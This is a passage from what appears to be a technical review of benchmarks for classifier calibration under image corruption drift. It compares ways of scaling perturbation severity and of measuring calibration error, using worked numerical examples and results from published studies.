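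Mintun, Kirillov and Xie found the same effect in a different way. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021), they built ten new perturbation types that look unlike those in ImageNet-C, and chose severity levels so that an ordinarily trained network would make about as many errors on the new set as on ImageNet-C. Its error rates were 57.7% on the new set and 58.1% on ImageNet-C. They also tested a network trained with Patch Gaussian, which adds patches of noise to the training images, similar to the noise in ImageNet-C. That network's error rate was 49.3% on ImageNet-C and 56.6% on the new set, so the two sets were no longer equally hard.

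Their match also holds only for the average over all perturbation types. The ordinary network's error on individual types in the new set ranged from 32% to 85%. Tomani and colleagues' search could match each type separately, which would remove this spread for the reference model.

A designer could avoid a shared reference by running the search separately for each model, as the algorithm of Tomani and colleagues does. This suits recalibration, where each model needs images that cover its own decline in accuracy. It is less suitable for choosing between models, because the more robust model is tested on noisier images. In deployment, a camera with a dirty lens would give either model the same images.

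Two levels with the same average accuracy can also require very different confidence. Suppose average accuracy is 50% at both. At the first level, a mild haze covers every image and the model has a 50% chance of being right on each, so its confidence should be about 0.5 on every image. At the second, the perturbation barely changes half of the images, where accuracy is 90%, and badly damages the rest, where accuracy is 10%. A model that can tell which images are damaged should give a confidence of about 0.1 on those and 0.9 on the others.

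Some perturbation types can reach the low accuracy targets only at absurd strengths. The strongest brightness change in ImageNet-C still leaves more than half of the answers correct. To lower accuracy to chance, the designer would have to make the pictures almost white, which would no longer test how the model handles bright images.

### Matching what a viewer can still see

The same perturbation setting can have opposite effects on two images. Brightening an already bright photograph washes out the objects in it, while brightening a dark one makes them easier to see. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures strength separately for each image, by how much visual information the perturbation removes.

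One way to scale perturbation strength is to use a formula called visual information fidelity (VIF), which estimates how much information a person could extract from the altered image as a share of what they could extract from the original. It splits both images into components of different sizes and directions, from broad shapes to fine texture. It models the damage to each component as a weaker signal plus added noise, and the eye and brain as a further source of noise. Then it compares how much information gets through from the altered image and from the original.

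For a single component, with signal variance s², visual noise of variance n², weakening factor g and added noise of variance d², the calculation is

VIF = log(1 + g²s² / (d² + n²)) / log(1 + s² / n²)

Suppose s² = 15 and n² = 1. The original image then carries ½·log₂(1 + 15/1) = 2 bits. If blur halves the signal (g = 0.5) and some noise is added (d² = 0.25), the altered image carries ½·log₂(1 + 3.75/1.25) = 1 bit. Half of the information remains, so VIF is 0.5. The full measure sums the information over all components of each image before dividing.

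Shen and colleagues define visual change as

Δᵥ = max(0, 1 − VIF)

Visual change is 0 for an unchanged image and 1 for one that keeps nothing of the original. VIF can exceed 1 if an alteration improves the picture, and the maximum in the formula sets visual change to 0 in those cases. In the paper's example, a trace of frost on a photograph gives a visual change of 0.005, and two heavier coatings give 0.71 and 0.96.

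#### What ImageNet-C leaves out

To build a test set, Shen and colleagues choose a random perturbation parameter from the full range for each of 50,000 images, compute the visual change, and sort the images into 40 bins by the size of that change. They measure accuracy in each bin, fit a smooth decreasing curve to the results, and use the area under it as the score. This score is the average accuracy over all degrees of visual change, weighted equally.

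This also made it possible to check how much of the range ImageNet-C covers. A bin counted as covered if it held at least 20 images.

| Perturbation type | Range covered by ImageNet-C | Range covered by random settings |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 59.0% | 100% |
| Gaussian blur | 56.4% | 97.4% |
| Defocus blur | 53.8% | 92.3% |
| Shot noise | 46.2% | 59.0% |
| Frost | 43.6% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 43.6% | 87.2% |
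| Impulse noise | 38.5% | 64.1% |
| Motion blur | 33.3% | 97.4% |
| Glass blur | 33.3% | 94.9% |

ImageNet-C has no defocused images with a visual change below 0.2 and almost no noisy ones below 0.5. Drift starts in this mild range, and images from a slowly failing camera may stay in it for most of the camera's life. A benchmark that starts above this range can show that a model is overconfident on badly damaged images, but not when the overconfidence began.

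Random settings don't guarantee full coverage either. For shot and impulse noise, the visual change rises very steeply with the parameter, so evenly drawn settings nearly all produce strong noise. Shen and colleagues fix the start of the curve at the model's clean accuracy and interpolate. This is reasonable for accuracy, but calibration error may not rise or fall steadily as drift grows, so a researcher adapting the method would need real data in the gaps. They would also need more images per bin, since an accuracy near 50% measured on 20 images has a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

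The missing range changed the ranking of some models. Under Gaussian noise, two versions of the NoisyMix network had nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet-C, but the newer one did better over the full range. The network SIN was ahead of another network, SIN_IN_IN, on ImageNet-C but behind it over the full range. Shen and colleagues attributed both changes to the lack of mildly noisy images in ImageNet-C.

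#### What the human results add

Shen and colleagues also recruited 7,718 people through an online work platform. They saw each image for a fifth of a second and picked one of 16 categories. This produced about 70,000 answers for altered images and 50,000 for the originals. The scale comes entirely from the formula, but the answers can be used to check it.

In this check, human accuracy fell along nearly the same curve for four kinds of noise (shot, impulse, Gaussian and uniform), and five kinds of blur formed another such group. Within each group, equal visual change was about equally hard for people. Frost, brightness and the remaining types each followed a different curve, with accuracy starting to drop at different points. A blur and a frost with equal visual change therefore aren't necessarily equally hard, even for people, whose vision the formula is meant to imitate.

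Networks depart from the formula more than people do. Above a visual change of 0.8, most of the 21 models recognised images with uniform noise better than images with Gaussian noise, though people found the two equally hard. Three models were more accurate than people under Gaussian noise once the visual change passed 0.85. Equal levels on a scale based on human vision may therefore not be equally hard for a model. If a model's accuracy differs between two perturbations, its confidence must also differ for it to stay calibrated.

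Unlike the others, this scale relates a model's failures to what a person would notice. This matters a great deal when a model's confidence stays at 95% while its accuracy collapses. An operator looking at the image would probably see the problem at a visual change of 0.9, but a failure at 0.2 would be much harder to catch by eye.

### Measuring strength with image-quality scores

Benchmark designers commonly use three measures of how far one image is from another, all borrowed from engineers who work on compression and image restoration.

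- Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares the images pixel by pixel. With pixel values between 0 and 1 it is 10·log₁₀(1/MSE), where MSE is the mean squared difference. The unit is the decibel, and lower means worse.
- Structural similarity (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small patches. Identical images score 1.
- Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) runs both images through a neural network and measures how far apart its internal responses are. Identical images score 0, and higher means worse.

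PSNR can be checked by hand. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 has a mean squared difference of 0.0064, which gives 21.9 decibels, and Becker and colleagues measured 22.3 on real photographs. At a standard deviation of 0.38, the formula gives 8.4 decibels and they measured 10.6. The gap widens because pixel values can't go below black or above white, which removes part of the strongest noise.

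#### Severity–strength curves

Becker and colleagues leave every benchmark's levels as they are and measure how strong each one is. For each perturbation type and level they average a measure over all images:

strength(type, level) = (1/N) · Σ d(clean image, perturbed image)

where d is PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS. Plotting the result against the level gives a severity–strength curve. The table shows their figures for some of the ImageNet-C types, measured on everyday photographs from the COCO collection.

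| Perturbation type | PSNR in decibels, levels 1 to 5 | LPIPS, levels 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 22.3, 19.0, 15.8, 13.1, 10.6 | 0.33, 0.42, 0.51, 0.60, 0.66 |
| Defocus blur | 24.6, 23.6, 22.2, 21.4, 20.7 | 0.28, 0.34, 0.43, 0.49, 0.53 |
| Fog | 13.9, 12.9, 12.3, 12.2, 11.8 | 0.21, 0.26, 0.31, 0.34, 0.40 |
| Saturation | 22.9, 20.8, 22.9, 15.5, 12.7 | 0.11, 0.19, 0.08, 0.26, 0.34 |
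| Elastic transform | 14.4, 12.8, 18.7, 18.6, 18.2 | 0.42, 0.51, 0.21, 0.33, 0.40 |

The standard deviation of Gaussian noise rises in growing steps, but LPIPS rises almost evenly from level 1 onwards. The step from the clean image to level 1 accounts for half of the total LPIPS distance. This agrees with what Shen and colleagues found using a different measure, and suggests that ImageNet-C's noise levels really do skip the early range.

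For saturation and elastic transform, level 3 is milder than level 2 by both measures. A drop in a model's calibration error at level 3 may therefore be due to the weaker perturbation rather than to the model.

The measures also rank corruptions differently. Fog at level 1 is worse than Gaussian noise at level 3 by PSNR, but milder than Gaussian noise at level 1 by LPIPS. Fog shifts the colour of nearly every pixel, which lowers PSNR sharply, but it leaves fine texture cleaner than noise does.

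A low PSNR does not reliably mean that an image is hard to classify. The strongest brightness change has a lower PSNR than the strongest contrast change (9.4 versus 12.9 decibels), but in Tomani and colleagues' accuracy figures, the model was right 57% of the time under the brightness change and 6% under the contrast change. The PSNR and accuracy figures come from different photographs, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. These results support Becker and colleagues' caution in calling their measurements descriptive rather than predictive.

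#### Setting levels by a quality target

Other designers use the measures to choose the levels. In *Learning Ordinal Degradation Representations with Textual Priors for Diffusion-Based Blind Image Super-Resolution*, Liao, Weng and colleagues (2026) train a model to repair damaged photographs, and they replace each damage setting with the average LPIPS distance it causes. They do this because the settings for different types of damage have different ranges and even run in opposite directions. For example, a higher JPEG quality means less damage, while a higher noise variance means more. A benchmark designer can get five evenly spaced levels by picking five evenly spaced LPIPS values and looking up the setting that produces each.

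For every corruption type that also exists in ImageNet-C, such as motion blur, *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* sets each severity level so that its average structural similarity (SSIM) equals that of the ImageNet-C version at the same level. If a model is then worse calibrated under the 3D version of motion blur, the cause is less likely to be the amount of blur and more likely to be the role of depth. However, any uneven spacing between ImageNet-C's levels carries over to the 3D ones.

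*RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for models that estimate motion and depth from video, scales perturbations more strictly. It uses only one level for each of its 20 perturbation types, because running one model on all of them already produces 2.1 terabytes of data. It sets the strength of each type so that SSIM falls to about 0.7, or to about 0.2 for the four kinds of noise. SSIM is much more sensitive to noise than to blur, so a common target of 0.7 would have paired obvious blur with faint noise.

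The exception is needed because the method has a weakness, which is that SSIM doesn't measure visible strength equally well for all perturbation types. Oei and colleagues had to set the second target by eye, then checked it with a small user study. Participants saw a clean frame beside three damaged versions with SSIM values of 0.95, 0.7 and 0.2, and chose the one that looked "reasonably" corrupted, meaning clearly damaged but still close to the original. Over 140 comparisons, they agreed with the benchmark's choice 87% of the time, and each participant agreed at least 70% of the time.

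This supports the general range of the targets, but the test is coarse because the three options were far apart and the study covered 5 of the 20 types. Participants also judged each type on its own, so the study did not check whether a noisy frame and a blurred one looked equally bad, as the two targets are meant to ensure.

SSIM values from different projects may not be comparable. Oei and colleagues report an SSIM of 0.20 for Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.115. Becker and colleagues' figures correspond to an SSIM of 0.98 for a standard deviation of 0.12. The images differ, but hardly enough to explain such a large gap, so the two groups probably computed SSIM with different settings. A benchmark that defines its levels by an SSIM target needs to publish its SSIM code along with the target.

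#### Why these measures fail for geometric changes

All these measures compare each part of the altered image with the same part of the original. This works for noise and blur, which leave everything in place, but not when the picture moves. For example, if an image of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, shifts sideways by one pixel, every black pixel becomes white and every white pixel becomes black. PSNR then falls to 0 decibels, its lowest possible value, although the picture looks the same.

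VIF also has this limitation, and Shen and colleagues restrict their method to changes that leave objects in place. LPIPS tolerates small movements better, but its scores for rotated or stretched images depend on what its network learned, so Shen and colleagues preferred a measure with a fixed mathematical definition. For rotation, shift, shear and zoom, the practical choices are fixed settings and matched accuracy.

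The quality measures described here also need the clean original. A benchmark always has one, because its damaged images are made from clean ones. The operator of a real camera has only the damaged picture, so they can't work out where their own drift lies on a PSNR or VIF scale.

### Which scale fits which question

An operator who knows how their equipment ages needs fixed parameters in physical units. If a mount can slip by up to 15 degrees, or a sensor's noise doubles over five years, the operator wants to know the calibration error at those settings. They would first have to convert levels based on accuracy or appearance back into physical units.

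Matched accuracy is better for testing whether confidence falls as fast as accuracy. It spreads the test evenly over the model's decline in accuracy and makes errors under different perturbation types comparable. The report on such a test has to name the reference model, and a comparison between models should use the same images for all of them.

The levels should follow visual change if the concern is whether people would notice a problem before the model's confidence misleads them. This applies when a radiologist reviews the same scans as the software, but not when nobody watches the system. Image-quality scores are most useful for comparing two programs that produce the same kind of damage, or for finding levels that are out of order.

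A benchmark can report perturbation strength on more than one scale. Becker and colleagues keep the original settings and publish the measured strength beside them, and a designer can also add the accuracy of a named reference model at each level. Readers can then order the calibration results by whichever quantity matters to them. For perturbations such as saturation, where level 3 is milder than level 2, readers need these added measures to make sense of the order.

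## How calibration is measured at each level of drift

At every severity level, the experimenter records the model's confidence for each image and whether the prediction was right. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual summary of these data. It is easy to compute, but it tends to be too high on small test sets, and it can be zero even when the confidences are useless for telling right predictions from wrong ones. A graded benchmark therefore needs a few other measures.

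### ECE and the reliability diagram

To compute ECE, the experimenter divides the range from 0 to 1 into B intervals, or bins, and puts each prediction into the bin that contains its confidence. ECE is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, N is the total, acc(b) is the share of the bin's predictions that are correct, and conf(b) is their average confidence. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, and Lehmann and colleagues still do.

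A reliability diagram plots the same comparison, with confidence on the horizontal axis, accuracy on the vertical axis and one point per bin. Points on the diagonal are calibrated, and points below it are overconfident. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, recommends placing each point at the bin's average confidence rather than at its midpoint. With 15 equal-width bins, the top bin runs from 0.933 to 1 and has a midpoint of 0.967. If a network's confidences in that bin are nearly all 0.999 and its accuracy is 0.967, using the midpoint would put the point on the diagonal and hide an overconfidence of about three percentage points.

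Suppose a model classifies 1,000 images, first clean and then under strong drift, and gives only two different confidences:

| Condition | Confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.95 | 600 | 570 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Clean | 0.65 | 400 | 240 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Strong drift | 0.95 | 400 | 220 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Strong drift | 0.65 | 600 | 210 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

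On clean data, ECE is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. Under drift, it rises to 0.4 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.34, and both points on the reliability diagram drop far below the diagonal. The model gives the higher confidence to 400 drifted images, compared with 600 clean ones, but this lowers its average confidence only from 0.83 to 0.77, while accuracy falls from 0.81 to 0.43.

### The direction of the error

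ECE uses absolute values, so it is the same for a model that is 10 points too confident and one that is 10 points too cautious. The signed gap keeps the direction:

signed gap = average confidence − accuracy

In the example, the signed gap is +0.02 on clean data and +0.34 under drift. These match the ECE values because no bin is underconfident. If half of a model's predictions have confidence 0.9 and are right 80% of the time, and the other half have confidence 0.6 and are right 70% of the time, ECE is 0.10 but the signed gap is zero.

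*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) expresses the calibration error as the sum of an overconfident part and an underconfident part. The difference between the two parts is the signed gap. In the last case above, each part is 0.05.

The signed gap needs no bins, and random error is as likely to push it down as up. In the example with 1,000 drifted images, its standard error is about 1.5 points, so even a small test set can show a gap of 34 points.

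### A useless model with perfect ECE

If the model assigned a confidence of 0.43 to every drifted image, its ECE would be zero, because it classifies exactly 43% of them correctly. Like the spam filter that assigns every message a 50% probability of being spam, it would be calibrated, but its confidence would not help distinguish correct predictions from wrong ones.

Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, measured a widely used vision transformer's accuracy on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, then used that number as the confidence for every prediction on 40,000 others. This lowered ECE from 0.094 to 0.002, while temperature scaling lowered it to 0.026. Accuracy stayed at 85.1% because the predicted classes did not change. The constant confidence would therefore rank first in a paper that reported only accuracy and ECE,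 and Chidambaram and Ge list several influential papers that report little else.

Measuring ECE separately at each level of drift partly guards against this trick. In the worked example, a constant confidence of 0.81, chosen on clean data, has an ECE of 0 on that data but 0.38 under strong drift. However, a model could still get an ECE of 0 at every level by estimating how noisy the images are and giving all images at the same level a confidence equal to its accuracy there. Such a model is better than one that ignores the drift, but its confidence doesn't separate right predictions from wrong ones within a level.

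### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes. Applied to the question "was the prediction right?", it is

Brier = (1/N) · Σ (confidence − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. A right prediction at confidence 0.95 adds 0.0025 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.9025.

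The score splits into three parts. If g stands for a group of predictions with the same confidence, and acc for overall accuracy, then

Brier = calibration − resolution + uncertainty

- calibration = Σ_g (n_g/N) · (conf(g) − acc(g))²
- resolution = Σ_g (n_g/N) · (acc(g) − acc)²
- uncertainty = acc · (1 − acc)

The calibration term is a squared relative of ECE. Resolution measures how far the groups differ in accuracy, so it is high when the model separates easy images from hard ones. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right. For the drifted data the parts are as follows (small differences come from rounding):

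| Confidences | ECE | Calibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.65 (original) | 0.34 | 0.118 | 0.010 | 0.245 | 0.354 |
| 0.43 for every image | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| 0.55 and 0.35 (calibrated) | 0 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.245 | 0.236 |

The last two rows have the same ECE, but the model that distinguishes the two groups has a better Brier score. The difference is only 0.010 because drift has left the groups just 20 points apart in accuracy. In a real benchmark, an experimenter could easily overlook such a small difference beside an uncertainty term of 0.245.

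The Brier score also rises when a model loses accuracy but stays perfectly calibrated, so an increase with drift severity does not prove that calibration has worsened. For a calibrated confidence c, the average penalty is c(1 − c), which is 0.048 at a confidence of 0.95 and 0.248 at 0.55. Between the clean and the drifted data, the original model's score rises from 0.126 to 0.354. About half of that increase comes from worse calibration, and the rest from lower accuracy and resolution.

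There are two versions of the Brier score, and they behave very differently at low accuracy. Lehmann and colleagues use the multiclass version, which adds up the squared errors over all K classes and runs from 0 to 2:

multiclass Brier = (1/N) · Σᵢ Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)²

where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Take a ten-class model that noise has reduced to guessing, and which gives each class a probability of 0.1. It is calibrated, and its multiclass score is 0.90, close to what one would expect for a model that knows nothing. Its right-or-wrong score is 0.09, better than that of a calibrated model with 55% accuracy, because it is easy to predict that a pure guess will be wrong. On a benchmark that runs down to chance, the right-or-wrong score can thus rise and then fall again as drift grows. The multiclass version doesn't have this problem, and Roschewitz and colleagues also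 point out that it covers the calibration of every class and needs no bins.

### Negative log-likelihood

Negative log-likelihood (NLL), which temperature scaling minimises, is the average negative log of the probability the model gives to the correct class. Like the Brier score, it is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probabilities. NLL also rises when accuracy falls, even if the model stays calibrated, because a less accurate calibrated model has to spread its probability more evenly. The guessing model just described has an NLL of log 10, or about 2.3.

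NLL and the Brier score differ most in how they penalize very confident mistakes. The NLL penalty is 4.6 when a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.01, and 9.2 when the probability is 0.0001. The Brier penalty hardly changes between the two and cannot exceed 2. A few extreme mistakes can therefore dominate NLL at a high severity level. Chidambaram and Ge obtained an infinite NLL for two recalibration methods that sometimes gave the correct class a probability of exactly zero.

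Both scores were worse for their constant-confidence model, with NLL rising from 0.65 to 1.45 and the Brier score from 0.227 to 0.275, while temperature scaling improved both. But the rise in NLL overstates the harm done by constant confidence, because Chidambaram and Ge divided the leftover probability equally among the other 999 classes. Whenever the model was wrong, the correct class therefore had a probability of about 0.00015. The misclassified images account for 1.31 of the 1.45, so most of the penalty comes from discarding the probabilities the model gave its second- and third-ranked classes.

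### What the bins do to ECE

Most real networks give more than two different confidences, and how the experimenter groups them into bins affects the measured calibration. Equal-width bins each cover the same range of confidence. Equal-mass bins each hold the same number of predictions, so they are narrower where predictions are dense.

Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) note in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* that networks give most images a very high confidence, so one or two of the equal-width bins usually determine most of ECE. They favour equal-mass bins, partly because the ranking of recalibration methods was more stable with them when the number of bins changed. Equal-mass bins also suit graded benchmarks because confidences usually spread out as drift grows, which changes the number of predictions in each equal-width bin from level to level.

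Bins of either kind can hide errors. Suppose one bin holds 100 predictions at confidence 0.94, all correct, and 100 at 0.99, of which 93 are correct. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.965, so the bin's gap is zero, although every confidence in it is off by about six points. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that, with unlimited data, binning never overstates the calibration error. They also tested a recalibrated ImageNet network on 25,000 photographs. With 15 bins, its calibration error seemed to be about 0.02, but finer bins showed it was at least twice that.

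Finer bins cause the opposite error because they contain fewer predictions. ECE counts every gap between confidence and accuracy as positive, so gaps that arise by chance inflate it. For a perfectly calibrated model tested on 1,000 images, with 15 equal-mass bins of about 67 predictions, chance alone produces an ECE of about 0.02 if accuracy in each bin is 95%. If accuracy in each bin is 50%, the ECE is about 0.05, because outcomes vary most when right and wrong are equally likely. A model that stayed perfectly calibrated while drift halved its accuracy would therefore appear to become steadily less calibrated. With 10,000 images, the two figures fall to about 0.007 and 0.015. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) stresses that an estimate of ECE has to allow for both chance gaps and cancellation inside bins.

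Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, show that the upward bias in estimates of calibration error grows at an increasing rate as the test set shrinks, and that it is worst for well-calibrated models. This makes comparisons before and after recalibration unfair, because the recalibrated model's error is overestimated more. In their experiments, small test sets made recalibration look less effective than it was, and sometimes harmful.

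### Subtracting the bias

Meteorologists developed a correction for this bias, and Kumar and colleagues analysed it for machine learning. It applies to the squared calibration error and subtracts from each bin the part of the squared gap that chance should produce:

squared error ≈ Σ_b (n_b/N) · [ (conf(b) − acc(b))² − acc(b)·(1 − acc(b)) / (n_b − 1) ]

If a bin holds 20 predictions with an average confidence of 0.7, and 12 of them are right, the squared gap between confidence and accuracy is (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01. The correction is 0.6 × 0.4 / 19 = 0.013. Subtracting it gives a slightly negative result, about −0.003, so a ten-point gap in such a small bin is no evidence of miscalibration. In the drifted example, the smaller group has 400 predictions, so its correction is only 0.0006 and makes no practical difference.

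Without the correction, the bias in the squared error is roughly B/N, where B is the number of bins and N is the number of predictions. Kumar and colleagues prove that the test set must grow in proportion to B (ignoring logarithmic factors) for the uncorrected estimate, but only in proportion to √B for the corrected one. Going from 25 bins to 100 would therefore require four times as many images without the correction and twice as many with it.

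*h-calibration* (2025) uses the correction only with equal-mass bins, because equal-width bins may contain too few predictions for a stable result. The formula divides by zero when a bin contains only one prediction. The correction also doesn't account for errors that cancel inside a bin.

### Estimates without bins

No estimator can solve the cancellation problem completely. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) shows that for any estimator of the squared calibration error, there is some distribution of data on which it is badly wrong on average, however large the test set. A network with continuous outputs almost never gives exactly the same confidence twice, so nobody can observe its accuracy at one exact confidence. Every estimator therefore relies on the assumption that accuracy is similar at similar confidences, and the methods below differ in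 how they use it.

**Smooth ECE.** A tiny change in confidence can cause a huge change in the true ECE. Suppose a two-class model gives class A a probability of 0.5 for every input, and half the inputs belong to class A. The model is perfectly calibrated. If it instead gives 0.501 to the inputs that belong to class A and 0.499 to the rest, its calibration error jumps to 0.499, even though each prediction moved by only 0.001. *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) avoids such jumps by averaging over neighbouring predictions before measuring the gap, with weights that fall off smoothly with distance. In this example, the two groups are averaged together, so the error stays close to zero.

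The bandwidth, which is the width of this averaging window, acts like bin width. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) fixes it at 0.05 instead of letting the software choose, so that the results resemble those of a binned ECE with bins 0.05 wide. A fixed bandwidth also suits a graded benchmark, because one chosen by the software could change the amount of smoothing from level to level.

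**Comparing neighbours.** Chatterjee and Barber's own measure, rankECE, has no width to set. The experimenter sorts the predictions by confidence, computes "correct minus confidence" for each, multiplies each difference by the next one in the list, and averages the products. If neighbours have the same confidence c and true accuracy a, the expected product is (a − c)². With confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.6, the product is 0.01 when both predictions are right, −0.09 when one is, and 0.81 when neither is. The average is 0.09, or 0.3². Chance errors in the two neighbours are independent, so they cancel on average. The expected result is never above the true squared error, and it falls far below it only if accuracy changes sharply between neighbouring confidences. The basic method assumes that no two confidences are equal, so it is worth checking for ties in networks that round many confidences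 to exactly 1.

**Checking the direction on held-out data.** The V-ECE method of Berta and colleagues divides the test predictions into five parts. It fits a recalibration function on four of them, then uses that function only to judge whether each confidence in the fifth is too high or too low. If a confidence is judged too high, the method adds confidence minus correctness (1 if the prediction is right, 0 if it is wrong) to a total, and if too low, it adds the reverse. Wrong judgements can only lower the expected total, so the average is a lower bound on the true error.

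Berta and colleagues compared 17 estimators of calibration error using the predictions of 176 two-class models. They drew new labels from known probabilities, so they knew the true error. For absolute error, the kind ECE measures, most estimators that fit and measure on the same data were too high in 69% to 98% of cases, compared with 13% to 34% for the V-ECE variants. Yet ordinary ECE with 15 equal-mass bins was statistically tied with the default V-ECE in overall accuracy. The models used tabular data rather than images, and half of them had a true error below 0.012, which is more typical of clean data than of strong drift. When the true error is 0.34, all reasonable estimators will give roughly the same value, so the choice between them matters mainly at mild levels of drift.

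### An upper bound from the Brier score

Most of the estimates above can understate calibration error, which is more dangerous than overstating it if someone will rely on the model. Gruber and Buettner propose the square root of the Brier score as an upper bound. The bound holds because the Brier score equals the calibration term plus a remainder, uncertainty minus resolution, that is never negative. In their tests, the bound hardly changed with the size of the test set.

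The bound is tight only for accurate models. In the drifted example, the square root of the calibration term is 0.34 and the bound is 0.59. The calibrated version of the same model has a true calibration error of zero, but its bound is still 0.49. At high severity levels, an operator can therefore learn very little from the bound about how well calibrated a model is.

The Brier score is much more useful for measuring the effect of recalibration at one severity level. Gruber and Buettner prove that if a recalibration method never maps two different predictions to the same one, the change in the Brier score equals the change in squared calibration error. In the example, recalibrating 0.95 and 0.65 to 0.55 and 0.35 lowers the score from 0.354 to 0.236, and the difference of 0.118 is the whole calibration term. Temperature scaling meets this condition, but replacing every prediction with a constant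 confidence does not. The result also doesn't cover comparisons between two models or two severity levels, because accuracy and resolution may differ as well.

### Calibration for each class

ECE as graded benchmarks use it is a top-label measure, which means it looks only at the class the model predicts and mixes all classes together. Suppose a network labels 100 pictures "cat" and 100 "dog", always with confidence 0.8, and is right about 95 of the cats and 65 of the dogs. Together it is right 80% of the time, and ECE is zero. Class-wise calibration error treats each class separately:

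class-wise error = (1/K) · Σₖ Σ_b (n_bk/N) · |acc(b,k) − conf(b,k)|

For each class k, the experimenter bins the probabilities the model gives that class on all images and compares them with how often the class is correct. With only cats and dogs as classes, the result would be 0.15. The measure also covers classes the model didn't predict. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a patient with a 50% chance of a benign tumour and a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer. The treatment may depend on the 10% figure, which ECE ignores.

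The choice of calibration measure can change the conclusion. Nixon and colleagues recalibrated an ImageNet network with histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin on held-out data. ECE fell from 0.067 to 0.015, but class-wise error, which treats each class separately, fell only from 0.224 to 0.181. Some of that remaining error is probably noise, since the standard ImageNet validation set has just 50 photographs per class. With many classes, most of the probabilities are also close to zero, and they can dominate the result unless the experimenter excludes those below a threshold such as 0.01. Class-wise error is most practical for problems with few classes and many images of each, as in much medical screening.

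### Selective prediction

In many systems the operator can decline to use a prediction and ask a person instead. Selective prediction tests whether confidence scores are a good guide to when to do this. The experimenter keeps only the most confident predictions and measures their error rate. The fraction kept is called the coverage, and plotting the error rate at every coverage from 0 to 100% gives a risk–coverage curve.

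Lehmann and colleagues report accuracy at 90% coverage. In the worked example, dropping the 100 least certain predictions raises accuracy from 81% to 83.3% on clean data, and from 43% to 43.9% under drift. Their second measure, the excess area under the risk–coverage curve, takes in all coverage levels. It is the area under the model's curve minus the area for a perfect ranking, which puts every right prediction before every wrong one. The excess area is 0.06 on clean data and 0.29 under drift. The constant confidence of 0.43 would give 0.36, the same as a random ranking.

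These measures depend only on the order of the confidences, so the original drifted model and its calibrated version have identical curves even though their ECE values are 0.34 and 0. Selective prediction therefore can't replace a calibration measure. The excess area separates the calibrated model (0.29) from the constant one (0.36) more clearly than the Brier score does, but accuracy at 90% coverage barely separates them (43.9% against 43%).

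Real systems usually apply a fixed confidence cut-off, because an operator who sees one image at a time can't rank it against the rest of the test set. Accepting every prediction above 0.9 keeps 600 clean images, 95% of them classified correctly. Under drift it keeps 400, with only 55% classified correctly. Accuracy above a fixed cut-off depends on both ranking and calibration, and it is easy to explain to users.

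### What to report at each level

A small set of measures covers the weaknesses described here:

| Report at each level | Reason |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, average confidence and signed gap | Shows whether confidence falls as fast as accuracy, and in which direction it errs |
| ECE with 15 equal-mass bins, beside the value that chance would give a calibrated model | Finds gaps that cancel in the average |
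| Multiclass Brier score and NLL | Covers all classes and reveals useless constant confidences |
| Excess area under the risk–coverage curve, and accuracy above a fixed cut-off | Shows whether confidence still picks out mistakes |

The first row is the most important because it needs no bins, has no upward bias, and shows whether a model responds to drift. Equal-width ECE is worth adding only for comparison with older results. At the clean and mild levels, where the true error may be smaller than the bias, the debiased estimate is more reliable than plain ECE.

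The chance value in the second row comes from simulation. Lane describes a method called consistency resampling, in which the experimenter draws confidences from the test results and generates new right-or-wrong outcomes from an assumed link between confidence and accuracy. If the assumed link is perfect calibration, the average ECE over many draws is the value expected from chance. The experimenter needs to repeat the simulation at each level of drift because the chance value changes with accuracy.

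For the other measures, the experimenter can estimate a margin of error by bootstrapping, which means drawing new test sets from the original images, with repeats allowed, and seeing how much the results vary. Every level shows the same scenes, so each draw should use the same images at all levels. This measures differences between levels more precisely than making a separate draw for each level.

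Reliability diagrams for every combination of perturbation type and level would take up too much space, but one each for clean data, a middle level and the strongest level would show where along the confidence range the calibration errors lie. Publishing the full list of probabilities and correct labels also takes little effort, and it lets others recompute the results with different bins or a future estimator without running the model again.

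## Combining the levels into a verdict on a whole deployment

A benchmark with 15 perturbation types at five levels produces 75 ECE values for every model, but someone choosing between two models usually wants a single value for each. The choice of rule for combining the values can change which model scores better. Every rule also depends on an assumption about the deployment, such as how often each level of drift occurs.

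### Pooling the predictions or averaging the levels

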